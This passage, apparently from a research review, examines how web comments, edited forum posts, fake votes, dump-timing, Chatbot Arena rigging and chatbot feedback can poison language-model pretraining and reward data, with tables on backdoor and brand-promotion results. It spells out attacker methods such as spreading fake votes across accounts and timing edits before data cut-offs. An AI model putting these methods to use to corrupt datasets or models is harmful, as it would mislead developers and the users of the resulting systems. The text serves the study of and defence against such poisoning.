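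Both figures assume that the attacker can post wherever there are comments. Graf and colleagues separately found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, accepted them from people without an account. If the attacker can use only those, the number of randomly chosen pages needed rises from 190,000 to more than 800,000. The researchers' own range of 100,000 to a million covers both cases.

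The researchers tested posting only on their own copies of a common blogging system, not on real websites. They note that real sites may have defences against automated comments that aren't visible in stored pages. A moderator might also delete a comment before the crawler returns. The true inclusion rate could therefore be well below 0.13%. It could also differ for other developers, because the estimate relies on the filters of one open project.

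Graf and colleagues found that buying advertisements on other people's pages doesn't work as a way to get text into a dataset. They checked more than a million advertising slots on stored pages and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, which a browser fills only when somebody opens the page. The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that filled the slots. Most of the advertisements appeared in separate frames, whose text a crawler doesn't get when it copies the page. A few slots put text on the page itself, but none of that text came from an advertiser.

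Graf and colleagues also tested how such comments affect a model trained on them. They wrote short texts that favour one brand over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault, and mixed them into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then tested the models on pairs of statements that were identical except that the two brand names were swapped. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the statement favouring the promoted brand, so an unbiased model scores about 50%. They measured it after pretraining and again after instruction tuning, in which the model learns from clean examples of good answers. The table gives the increase in percentage points over an unpoisoned model of the same size.

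| Model size | Poison as a share of the text | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Pretraining left a large bias, and in the bigger models instruction tuning removed most of it. These comments were written as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily catch. Comments in plain prose produced almost the same bias, 18.2 points, in the 1.3-billion-parameter model after pretraining, but instruction tuning removed all of it. Even the largest of these models is very small by current standards. If the trend continues, the bias would fade further in larger models, but five model sizes are too few to be sure.

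The brand experiment also needed far more text than the 250 documents behind the estimate of 190,000 pages. The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest poisoning rate, 0.001%, means 520,000 tokens. At about 50 tokens per comment, that is roughly 10,000 comments in the final data. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages. Unlike a secret trigger, Renault also appears in many texts the attacker didn't write, which can offset the attacker's claim.

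### Swapping the text under a fixed label

None of these studies looked at reward data, so the rest of this section is inference. In the apple experiment, the captions stayed the same while the pictures changed. A preference dataset that stored only links to the responses would have the same weakness. Suppose a forum comment with a good recipe for onion soup gets more votes than another recipe, so a dataset lists it as preferred and the other as rejected. Before a developer downloads the text, the preferred comment's author edits it to praise a particular brand of pan. The praise then enters training as the preferred response because of honest votes for the original recipe.

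The attacker would need to control a comment that is already on the list, but they wouldn't need fake votes or an expired domain, because forum users can usually edit their own comments. If they wanted the model to avoid certain text, they could put it in a comment marked as rejected.

The best-known preference datasets from forums contain the text itself. Text takes up little space, and SAA-Lab's *LitBench-Train*, with 43,827 pairs of short stories from Reddit, is only 276 megabytes. According to Stanford's description, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset includes the text of every comment along with its score and time of posting. Its successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds pairs from StackExchange and also comes as text files. So does Ai2's *compred*, the much larger collection behind *ComPO* (2024), a project that adapts models to the tastes of individual Reddit communities.

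Editing a Reddit comment now doesn't change any of these files. Researchers who use the older datasets typically download the published copy instead of collecting the comments again. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), for example, trained on the official Stanford release.

SAA-Lab's *LitBench-Test* is an exception. It lists 2,381 pairs of Reddit comments by ID and marks one of each pair as chosen and the other as rejected, but doesn't include their text. Users have to get the stories elsewhere, and if they fetch them from the live site, a story's author could have changed it in the meantime. The dataset tests how well models judge creative writing, so an altered story wouldn't train a reward model to prefer anything. It could make the model look better or worse than it is, and perhaps influence which one a developer picks.

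A swap can also happen before a dataset comes out, because readers vote on one version of a comment and the collector may copy a later one. Stanford excluded edited posts, but its published rules for comments include no such check. They exclude only comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question. An author could have collected votes with a helpful comment, then rewritten it before the researchers copied it. Releasing the text doesn't prevent this, because the file would pair the rewritten comment with the label earned by the original.

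Some projects have a further gap between listing posts and copying them. *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning* (2023) first collected the IDs of 1.6 million posts from a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly, then fetched the text and the community's verdict from Reddit itself. Fetching them would have taken a single program 33 days, but a hundred running in parallel finished in eight hours. Because theverdict was fetched along with the text, the label wasn't fixed in advance as it is in *LitBench-Test*, but it could still reflect an earlier version of the post than the one copied.

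### Timing an attack on forum data

Frontrunning would work on reward data if developers took votes from snapshots with a known date. StackExchange, the source of the 15 million pairs that Wang and colleagues used for WorldPM, has such snapshots. Stack Overflow promised a quarterly dump of all public contributions in *Stack Exchange CC data now hosted by the Internet Archive* (2014). The dates are still regular. The page for the Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) gives a cut-off of December 31. The schedule can fail, though. DevClass reported that the June 2023 dump was missing.

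An attacker could aim to have planted answers and fake votes in place on StackExchange on the last day of a quarter, the cut-off for the data dump. Content that moderators delete before then should be missing from the dump, but removing it the following week would make no difference. The attacker would therefore benefit from acting late, as on Wikipedia. The 6.5% figure for Wikipedia doesn't carry over to StackExchange, because it depends on how quickly Wikipedia's volunteers undo edits. An estimate for forum votes would require data on how long fake votes last before the site cancels them.

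It is also unclear how many AI developers still use the public dumps. Since July 2024, StackExchange has distributed them itself and required downloaders to agree not to train large language models on them, as heise's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI* reported. Volunteers still upload copies to the Internet Archive. Companies with a licence may receive the data in another way and at times outsiders don't know, which would make frontrunning much harder.

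The Pushshift project collected Reddit posts and comments as they appeared and published them in monthly files. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (Baumgartner, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes a version containing 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments from 2005 to April 2019. Each entry has its own retrieval time, and its text and score date from that moment rather than from the end of the month. An attacker would therefore have to predict when Pushshift would retrieve a particular comment, and knowing when the next file comes out wouldn't be enough. Reddit also makes the scores slightly inaccurate to confuse spammers, so a comment could appear to outscore another whose true score is slightly higher.

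An attacker can't add comments to an existing archive, so an attack that starts today can only reach data collected later. Pushshift, an archive of Reddit data, was open to the public until 2023, and Reddit now decides case by case who may use its own interface, according to *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025). Researchers still use the old files. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares Reddit with a social network for AI agents, took its Reddit data from an archived copy.

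Whoever prepares a dump can also add to it directly. The discussion thread *Fabricated data in posts xml for multiple all data dumps* documents a case from August 2025. A user noticed that the StackExchange dump files for several sites each contained one invented question and one invented answer that didn't exist on the live site. The answer for the cooking site recommended leaving milk at room temperature for three days. The company confirmed that it had added the entries on purpose and said it had expected users to find them quickly. Users in the thread suspected that the entries were a trap for AI companies that train on the data without paying.

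These entries would probably not have affected a reward model like WorldPM, because each invented question had only one answer, too few to make a pair. But a developer who turns forum posts into questions with reference answers could have picked them up. The StackExchange company is an insider, but the volunteers who put copies on the Internet Archive could also alter the files before passing them on, and a developer who doesn't compare the copies with the originals wouldn't notice.

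Wikipedia can supply reward data too. If a developer turns articles from a dump into questions, a false sentence that was online when the dump copied the article could become part of a reference answer. Frontrunning, or timing an edit so that it is online when the dump copies the article, would help little against the comparisons that Anthropic built from reverted edits in 2021. That method uses earlier versions of an article as well as the current one, so the vandal's text stays in the data as the rejected response and the timing of the dump hardly matters.

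### Comments and the data behind rewards

Comments on ordinary pages could enter reward data when developers generate questions from web collections. *ARES* drew some of its pages from DCLM, which comes from Common Crawl and uses the same text extraction program that Graf's team tested. But a comment is a poor way to influence a reference answer. The language model that writes the question is given the whole page and will usually base the question on the article rather than on a 38-word comment at the bottom. Developers also use only a small sample of the available pages. If 250 planted comments survive in a collection and a developer draws one page in a thousand, the expected number of poisoned pages in the sample is 0.25.

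A comment that gets this far is more likely to survive rewriting if it makes a plain claim than if it carries a trigger. Graf and colleagues had a language model paraphrase pages that contained planted comments, as some developers do to improve their pretraining data. Claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of the documents, while a trigger word survived in only 6.7%. Turning a page into a question involves similar rewriting, so it would probably remove most triggers too, but a false claim about a product could easily end up in the answer.

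Comments might also affect a reward without entering the reward data. A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so it could inherit a preference for Citroën from comments in the pretraining data. The results on instruction tuning suggest that later training would weaken such a preference. But the clean examples in that experiment taught the model to answer questions, and training on preference pairs might remove a different amount of the bias. The effect would also depend on whether developers build the reward model from the base model, which had a large bias, or from the instruction-tuned version, which kept little of it.

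## Can votes be faked to change what a reward model learns?

A preference pair from a forum records only which of two answers had the higher score. An attacker who reverses the order of the scores therefore reverses the label, without editing either answer. On many questions this would take only two or three votes. It is harder to say how often the forum would catch those votes before a developer copied the scores.

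### How many votes it takes to reverse a pair

An answer with two upvotes may be no better than one with a single upvote, so Wang and colleagues tested whether discarding pairs with such a narrow lead would help. They sorted StackExchange pairs into four groups by the size of the lead and compared reward models trained on each group. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, on RM-Bench (which tests, among other things, whether a model notices planted factual errors), and on average across all five benchmarks.

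| Lead of the preferred answer | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 votes | 79.9% | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| 3–5 votes | 84.2% | 73.6% | 71.3% |
| 6–10 votes | 85.5% | 73.2% | 71.3% |
| 11 votes or more | 85.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% |

The pairs with the closest vote counts did worst on RewardBench and best on RM-Bench, and the averages differ by only one point, so developers have little reason to drop close pairs. Most StackExchange answers have fewer than ten upvotes and many have none, so requiring a lead of eleven votes would probably discard most of the data.

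If one answer leads another by g votes, an attacker needs g + 1 votes to reverse the pair, in any mix of upvotes for the trailing answer and downvotes for the leading one. Reversing a lead of two votes takes three votes, which two accounts can supply because each can vote on both answers. Exactly g votes produce a tie, which removes the pair from the data. Votes beyond g + 1 only protect the reversal against later honest votes, because the label doesn't depend on the size of the lead.

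Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data was enough for Rando and Tramèr to corrupt a reward model. In WorldPM's 15 million pairs, 0.5% is 75,000 pairs. Wang and colleagues drew one pair per question, so the attacker would have to reverse pairs on 75,000 different questions. At two or three votes each, that comes to between 150,000 and 225,000 votes. The total would be higher for questions with more than two answers, because the attacker can't choose which two the developer draws. With three answers, any given pair has about a one in three chance of being drawn.

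A narrow topic would take far fewer votes. In the earlier example, 70 of 100 comparisons favoured one kind of answer, and flipping 21 of them overturned the majority. If those 21 pairs have leads of one or two votes, the attacker needs 42 to 63 votes.

Both figures are calculations, not experimental results. Rando and Tramèr's poison contained a secret trigger word, which a voter can't insert, so their 0.5% is only a rough guide to what faked votes could do. In the smaller example, the 21 flips decide the majority on the topic, but the reward model also learns from millions of other pairs and might not follow that majority.

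An attacker who can write answers as well as vote can also create new pairs by adding a second answer to a question that has only one, as most StackExchange questions do. If the existing answer has no votes, a single upvote makes the new answer the preferred response, whatever it recommends. This suggests that neglected questions are the easiest place to plant a preference, because few people vote on them and probably few people check them.

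### How other readers respond to a fake vote

The calculation assumes that fake votes don't change how honest readers vote. But readers can usually see the current score, and it may sway them.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, in *Social influence bias*, used a randomised experiment on a social news site to test whether fake votes influence later ones. They gave some comments an artificial upvote or downvote and compared their later ratings with those of untouched comments. The upvote made later positive ratings 32% more likely. Taylor (2013) summarises the study in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* and puts the increase in the final score at 25%. Downvotes had no clear effect overall, because some readers followed them and others corrected them with upvotes.

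On Reddit, the pattern for comments was almost the reverse. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a program that picked a new post every two minutes between September 2013 and January 2014. It randomly gave the post an upvote, a downvote or no vote, after a delay of up to an hour. Four days later it recorded the final score, and the researchers subtracted their own vote. A second program did the same with comments. The two experiments covered 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

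| Artificial vote | Change in average final score of posts | Change in average final score of comments |
|---|---|---|
| One upvote | +11.0% | No significant change |
| One downvote | −5.2% | −37.4% |

The results for comments matter most because preference datasets from Reddit typically compare comments. They suggest that an attacker would do better to vote down a competing comment than to vote up their own. One likely reason the two studies differ is that the sites ranked comments differently. Reddit ranks comments by score and by default displays only the top 200, so a comment with an early downvote may drop in the ranking before anyone can correct its score. Glenski and Weninger note that the site in the earlier study ranked comments by time alone, so a downvote would not have moved a comment.

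These percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a typical answer. On Reddit, a few comments with very high scores dominate the averages, and whether the upvotes appeared to help comments depended on how Glenski and Weninger handled those extremes. Most StackExchange answers also have so few votes that even a large percentage increase adds few more. For an answer with four votes, a 25% increase is one extra vote. That could save an attacker a vote on a close pair, but it wouldn't turn a few fake votes into a large lead.

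The two programs in the Reddit experiment cast about 129,000 votes in five months, roughly as many as the lower estimate for poisoning 0.5% of WorldPM would require. Glenski and Weninger checked periodically that Reddit hadn't blocked their accounts and were certain that it had counted every vote. But their votes were unusually hard to spot because they were random and favoured no user, topic or community, while an attacker's would have to favour something. Reddit's defences have also changed a great deal since 2014.

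### Bought votes and fake accounts

People have manipulated Reddit's votes for money and publicity for at least a decade. In 2016 the journalists Phil Harper and Jay McGregor got two invented stories onto the front page for less than $200 (SiliconANGLE, 2016). A public relations firm bought upvotes for a post about one of its campaigns, and the post became the most popular article in Reddit's main politics community. According to the firm's own account in The Next Web (2017), more than 50 media outlets covered the story within days.

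Other researchers tested fake accounts in Reddit communities of different sizes. Vice reported that with 50 accounts in a network security community, they easily put posts on its front page. They had less success promoting posts in a much busier world news community, but they could still push one down from 70 points to 30. Once a post falls far enough, Reddit stops showing it to most readers, so it has little chance to recover.

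These attackers had a harder task than someone who wants to poison a preference dataset. A post has to beat everything else in the community that day to reach the front page, whereas an answer only has to beat one other answer to the same question to reverse a preference pair, and the question can be years old. An attacker who could cause the same 40-point drop on StackExchange as in the world news community could reverse almost any pair there. But the Reddit attackers needed their votes to last only a few hours, while votes meant for a training set have to survive until somebody copies the data.

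### How forums remove fake votes

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, wrote in June 2026 that the site revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes every day (PPC Land, 2026). Social Media Today reported that this rate covered the previous three months. Reddit said in April, when it introduced labels for permitted bots, that it also removes about 100,000 automated accounts a day.

In July, Reddit said that it checks new accounts for suspicious signs before they can post, and that it uses language models to find coordinated behaviour that older systems missed. Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (2026) reported that accounts that look automated must prove that a human runs them. The systems catch about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reported that Reddit attributes the increase in detected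 spam mainly to better tools rather than more spam.

Reddit's two million revoked votes show that fake voting is common and that the site catches a lot of it, but not how many fake votes it misses, which is what a developer would need to know. PPC Land reported that volunteer moderators had seen bot farms use a privacy setting to hide their posting history, which makes coordinated accounts harder to recognise by hand, though Reddit's automatic systems don't depend on that setting.

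Removing fake votes makes an attack harder, but may not be enough to protect a small topic. If a site cancels 90% of fake votes and catches each one independently, an attacker who wants three votes to survive would have to cast about 30. For the 21 pairs in the earlier example, the total would rise from at most 63 votes to at most 630. In reality, the catches are unlikely to be independent, because a site that recognises a group of accounts can cancel all their votes at once. An attack might therefore either fail completely or go almost unnoticed.

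Much less is known about StackExchange, although it supplied all the pairs in WorldPM's main run. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021) examined fraud on the network's largest site, where users earn reputation points when others vote for their posts. It describes six kinds of fraud, four of which are used to raise a user's reputation. One is the voting ring, a group of users who vote for one another. Stack Overflow uses its own scripts to remove suspicious posts and takes back the points they earned, but it doesn't share information about the fraud it finds. It does keep records of users who have lost points, so the researchers looked for those users instead.

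Members of a voting ring inflate the scores of their own answers to earn points, but the effect on the data is the same as if they were trying to influence a language model. Forum data may therefore already contain some false labels that nobody planned as an attack on a reward. False labels scattered across unrelated questions would mostly act as noise.

An attacker with a particular aim, such as promoting one product, would be easier to catch because the votes form a pattern, which Reddit uses language models to detect. But if the attacker needs only two or three votes per question, they can be spread over many accounts and months, which makes them harder to detect because each question looks normal. Even if the site later cancels the fake votes, they still count in any copy of the scores that a developer has already made.

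### Rigging Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses visitors' votes to give each model a Bradley-Terry score, which determines its rank on a public leaderboard. A high rank is valuable advertising, so developers have a motive to cheat. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates two ways to rig the votes.

The obvious way to promote a model is to recognise it by its style and vote for it whenever it appears. This is slow because Arena had more than 190 models at the time, so a given model took part in only about 1% of comparisons. Moving it up one place could take over 10,000 votes, including those cast in comparisons that didn't involve it.

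Min and colleagues found a faster method that uses every comparison. A model's Bradley-Terry score depends on the strength of the models it has been compared with, so a vote between two other models can help the one the attacker is promoting. Suppose the promoted model is in 92nd place. Whenever the 91st-place model appears, the attacker votes for its opponent. The 91st-place model's score falls until the promoted model overtakes it, even if the two are never compared directly.

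To avoid contaminating the real leaderboard, the researchers used about 1.7 million published votes on 129 models. They treated 90% as past votes and could add the rest as votes by other users during the attack. The table shows the average gain for six models whose starting ranks averaged 92, when the attacker knew which models were answering.

| Fake votes | Voting only for the promoted model | Using every comparison |
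|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 to 1 place | 5 places |
| 20,000 | 2 to 5 places | 10 places |
| 50,000 | 12 to 13 places | 21 to 22 places |

Min and colleagues write that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a model's rank. The smallest attack in the table used 5,000 votes, about 0.3% of the published votes. A second set of 22 models, many of them near the top, gained less, rising two places on average.

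In practice the models are anonymous, so an attacker has to guess which ones are answering. The researchers trained a small classifier that picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time. In a more realistic simulation with those 25 models, the better version of their method gained five places on average. Even 100,000 votes from other users reduced that gain by only about one place.

Arena already looked for bots and unusual voting patterns, and it discarded votes if a response revealed which model had written it. Min and colleagues told its operators about the problem in September 2024 and tested three further defences:

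- Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack, in which the attacker abstained whenever the promoted model was absent. An attacker who varies those votes avoids the suspension.
- A statistical test for users who vote unlike everyone else caught several of the attacks. When the attacker mixed in about 20% normal votes, the test caught only 20% of cases, and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect.
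- Discarding votes that contradict a strong expectation, such as a win for a model that should lose at least 70% of the time, reduced the faster method's gain from ten places to six or seven.

The third defence would be harder to apply to a reward model. On a leaderboard, past votes show which of two models is expected to win. For two new responses to a new prompt, only a reward model can provide a comparable prediction, and rejecting every vote that contradicts its prediction would also remove the honest votes that could correct its mistakes.

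An attacker who wants to change what a reward model learns, rather than move a model up a leaderboard, doesn't need to know which model wrote a response. They only need to recognise the behaviour they want to reward, so hiding the models' names gives no protection. They also don't need to outvote anyone, because each Arena comparison has a single voter. By this reasoning, 500 fake votes would be enough to control 0.5% of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, provided that the operators included those votes when they released the data. This is again a calculation, and it assumes that one of the two chatbots shows the desired behaviour.

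### Upvotes inside a chatbot

An attacker can sometimes meet that last condition by writing the right prompt. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an ordinary user who can only write prompts and give a chatbot's responses a thumbs up or down. Its experiment concerns feedback inside a product, not votes on the public web.

The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rewards it when it gives the false one. The randomness matters because training can reinforce the false statement only if the model sometimes gives it, and there is little to reinforce if the model always does. In tests with such prompts, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false statement 43% of the time. Two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Zephyr-7B, gave it 47% and 68%.

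Hillel and colleagues then trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples of feedback, 200 from the simulated attacker and the rest from an ordinary public dataset. They used KTO, a method similar to DPO that learns from single responses marked as good or bad instead of pairs. Afterwards they asked the model about the same subjects without the attacker's instruction to choose at random.

One false claim was that an invented animal called a "wag" lives in the African jungle. The model picked this claim in 5% of multiple-choice questions before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had also included the question "What is a Wag?". For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. Scores on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would probably not have revealed the attack.

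The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the ordinary feedback does little to cancel the attacker's because it is about other things. This supports the idea that a small attack on a narrow topic can work in a large dataset, although honest forum votes on the same topic would counteract it more than unrelated feedback does.

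Poisoning had less effect on open-ended questions. When the researchers asked what a wag is without offering choices, the model went back to its original answer, even when 40% of up to 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception. With only 200 poisoned examples, the model wrote code that skipped a standard security check in 60% of open-ended tasks. Hillel and colleagues think this was easier because the model already knew both ways to write the code and only had to change its preference. If that is right, fake votes would be better at shifting a choice between familiar products than at teaching a model something new.

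The attack isn't limited to KTO, but its strength may depend heavily on the training method. Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment on the invented animal with DPO and describe the results as comparable, but the numbers are much lower than with KTO. They report an effect of 11% on multiple-choice questions, measured against the model before training, and false answers to 5% of open-ended questions.

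These experiments used small models and simulated feedback, and commercial chatbots may have safeguards that the researchers couldn't test. For example, a company could limit how much feedback it uses from any one account. Developers who train on published conversations may not be able to do this, because they would need to know which conversations came from the same person.

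## What do poisoned comparisons do to the trained model?

Poisoned comparisons change a reward model fairly easily, but they don't always change the policy trained with it. Rando and Tramèr measured this gap in 2023. Later experiments suggest that it depends largely on how often the policy already produces the behaviour the attacker wants to reward.

### The reward model changes first

Rando and Tramèr's backdoor is a secret word that makes harmful answers count as preferred. They planted it among the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs in Anthropic's preference dataset. They then trained reward models based on Meta's LLaMA-2 and measured how often these models scored the safer response higher. The table gives the results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

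| Poisoning rate | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

At the 0.5% rate, only 212 pairs were poisoned. The 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by a similar amount when the trigger was present, from 76.3% to 45.1%, and hardly changed without it.

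A reward model that always reversed the clean model's rankings would score about 27% on this test, so the reversal is almost complete at a poisoning rate of 5%. At 0.5%, the reward model no longer protects against harmful answers but favours them only weakly, preferring the harmful response in 57.5% of pairs, slightly worse than chance.

Rando and Tramèr then trained policies with these reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. They gave each policy 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and a clean reward model scored how harmful the answers were. The backdoor appeared in the policy at a poisoning rate of 5% and grew stronger at 10%. The result was the same for policies with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Answers to prompts without the trigger stayed harmless.

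The weak reversal at 0.5% explains only part of the gap between the reward model and the policy. At 4%, the reward model's reversal was nearly complete, yet the policy still behaved well.

The rest of the explanation is that an attacker who poisons ordinary fine-tuning data can supply the exact text the model should imitate, whereas in reinforcement learning the policy generates its own responses and the reward model scores them. The attacker therefore controls neither the text nor the score directly. If the policy refuses a harmful request every time, a corrupted reward model never receives a harmful answer to reward.

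According to Rando and Tramèr, more poison helps the attacker in two ways. It makes the reward model more confident in the wrong ranking, and it puts more prompts with the trigger into the reinforcement learning stage, because they used the same prompts for both stages. At 0.5%, only one prompt in 200 gives the policy a chance to discover that the secret word changes the reward. If a developer used forum votes for the reward model and unrelated prompts for reinforcement learning, the trigger might never come up, though this is an inference. It applies only to backdoors, since a planted preference for a brand could affect any prompt about that kind of product.

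The threshold can be lower than 5%. A poisoning rate of 3% was enough when training went through the prompts twice, although the backdoor was weaker than at 5%. It was also enough when all the poisoned comparisons were about one topic, murder, but the effect then mostly stayed within that topic.

Reinforcement learning makes the backdoor harder to plant, but it also makes a planted backdoor more general. When Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned a model on the poisoned data without reinforcement learning, the backdoor didn't carry over to new prompts and topics, but with reinforcement learning it did.

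### Promoting a company through Reddit data

The experiment closest to web-derived reward is in *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024), which tested attacks meant to make a model mention a chosen name with a chosen sentiment. The attacks used no secret word. They covered six names (Antifa, Coca Cola, Pfizer, Planned Parenthood, Refugees and Shell), with two sentiments per name and two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks. One dataset was the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose labels come from Reddit votes, and the other was the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data.

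The researchers had Google's PaLM 2 model rewrite replies that people had preferred to mention the name. In one example, a helpful answer about German bread ends by recommending Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. In an attack that praises a company, most of the added pairs rank the praising reply above a reply that the original voters had rejected. The other pairs rank criticism of the company below praise or below the rejected reply, which teaches the reward model that criticism is bad. The researchers added 3,500 pairs to the Reddit data, a poisoning rate of 1.0%, and 2,000 to Anthropic's, a rate of 4.6%.

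They then tested whether a 3-billion-parameter reward model would rank the poisoned reply above the one people had originally preferred. The training data did not include this comparison.

| Reward model | Reddit data | Anthropic data |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 64.7% | 22.2% |
| Poisoned | 89.8% | 87.8% |
| Poisoned, with a similar name swapped in | 75.4% | 63.8% |

The poisoned models preferred the rewritten replies at similar rates on the two datasets, but the poison raised that rate by 66 percentage points on Anthropic's data and only 25 on Reddit's. The clean Reddit model already preferred the rewritten replies about two times in three, for reasons unrelated to the attack. Accuracy on honest pairs again barely changed.

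For the last row, the researchers replaced the name in the test replies with a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca Cola. The preference weakened but remained above the clean model's figure for the original names. An attack meant to promote one company might therefore also benefit its competitors.

Without the pairs about criticism, the reward model learned to favour any mention of the name, whatever the sentiment. On the Reddit data, about 98% of replies with the wrong sentiment then scored higher than the replies people had originally preferred. This suggests that planting and upvoting praise on a forum may teach a reward model to favour talk about a product, but not praise in particular, unless the data also includes comparisons in which criticism loses.

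### How best-of-N selection amplifies a preference

Baumgärtner and colleagues trained their policy, an 11-billion-parameter model, with best-of-N selection instead of PPO. The policy writes N replies (here 32) to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. The policy then trains on the highest-scoring reply to each prompt, and the process repeats.

This can turn a rare behaviour into a common one very quickly. If a share p of the policy's replies praises the company, the probability that at least one of 32 replies does so is

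P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^32

When p = 1%, 28% of prompts produce at least one reply that praises the company, and when p = 5%, 81% do. If the reward model always picked the praising reply, a policy that praised the company in 1% of its replies would next train on a set in which 28% of the replies did. Another round would bring the share close to 100%. But if p is 0.01%, only 0.3% of prompts produce a praising reply, so there is almost nothing to amplify.

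The table gives the percentage of test prompts in the Reddit data for which the winning reply mentioned the name with the intended sentiment. This percentage grew rapidly in some cases and stagnated in others. The poisoned reward model chose the winning reply, so even the first column reflects its influence.

| Name and sentiment | Before selection training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
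|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer, positive | 29.8% | 96.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Shell, positive | 31.1% | 84.6% | 91.4% | 93.4% |
| Refugees, positive | 8.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% | 33.9% |
| Coca Cola, positive | 3.2% | 3.8% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
| Pfizer, negative | 9.7% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Shell, negative | 5.3% | 6.6% | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Baumgärtner and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the percentage tended to rise and reached at least 10% after three rounds. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Praise worked in 11 of 12 cases and criticism in 7 of 12. The most successful attacks would be hard to hide, because a chatbot that mentions Pfizer in nearly every answer would soon attract attention.

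However, the policy had already trained on the poisoned replies during supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers. In the Reddit experiment, that stage included 2,000 such replies, a poisoning rate of 5.1%. The policy had therefore learned to praise Pfizer before the reward model scored its output.

Baumgärtner and colleagues didn't run the attack on the reward model alone, but they estimate that it would probably work only if the clean policy already mentioned the name in more than about 5.3% of its replies. Few brands come up that often in general conversation. In the DPO experiments described below, one clean model mentioned Tesla in about 0.06% of its replies. At that rate, only about 2% of prompts would produce at least one mention in 32 replies.

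This is a serious obstacle for someone who can influence votes but not the fine-tuning data. It would be smaller on prompts that ask for a recommendation, where the model mentions well-known brands anyway. Hillel and colleagues similarly found it easier to shift a model's choice between things it already knew than to teach it something new.

The reverse attack, which pairs a poisoned policy with a clean reward model, has a similar limit. When the reward model selected among the policy's replies, it picked few that mentioned the name until most of the replies did. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore suggest taking fine-tuning data and reward data from different sources.

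### Changing something every reply has

An attack that targets the length of replies avoids the problem of rare behaviour, because every reply has a length and lengths vary. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested such an attack, RankPoison, in *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2023). It only flips labels, in pairs where people had preferred the shorter response. The researchers used 330,000 pairs about safety and trained a policy with 7 billion parameters using PPO.

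Flipping 5% of the labels had a modest effect on the reward model, which scored the longer response higher in 50.2% of pairs, up from 41.5%. The policy nevertheless wrote longer answers than a clean one on 73.1% of test prompts, and the average length rose from 63 to 86 tokens. Here a small change in the reward model was enough to clearly change the policy, the opposite of what Rando and Tramèr had found at low poisoning rates.

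Even so, the attack failed at 1% and needed about 3% to succeed. One possible reason is that every honest pair also contains information about length, so the flipped labels have to compete with the whole dataset. Honest pairs contain no information about a secret word, and they contain information about a brand only when users mention it.

RankPoison also had an advantage that a web attacker lacks, because it used a clean reward model to choose which labels to flip. Flipping labels at random among the suitable pairs made answers longer on only 57.1% of prompts.

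### How the effect grows with the poisoning rate

The experiments so far covered only a few models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) compared 22 models in eight scenarios, training them mainly with DPO. In four scenarios, the attacker tries to make a model mention Tesla, Trump, Starbucks or immigration. In the other four, the attacker tries to make it less helpful, truthful, honest or good at following instructions. In all eight, the attack should work only when the prompt ends with a trigger, here a short everyday question.

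In the first type, an AI model rewrote the preferred responses in about 4,800 pairs, 3% of Anthropic's dataset, to include the name. The second type flipped the labels in 3,098 pairs, 5% of UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses on several qualities.

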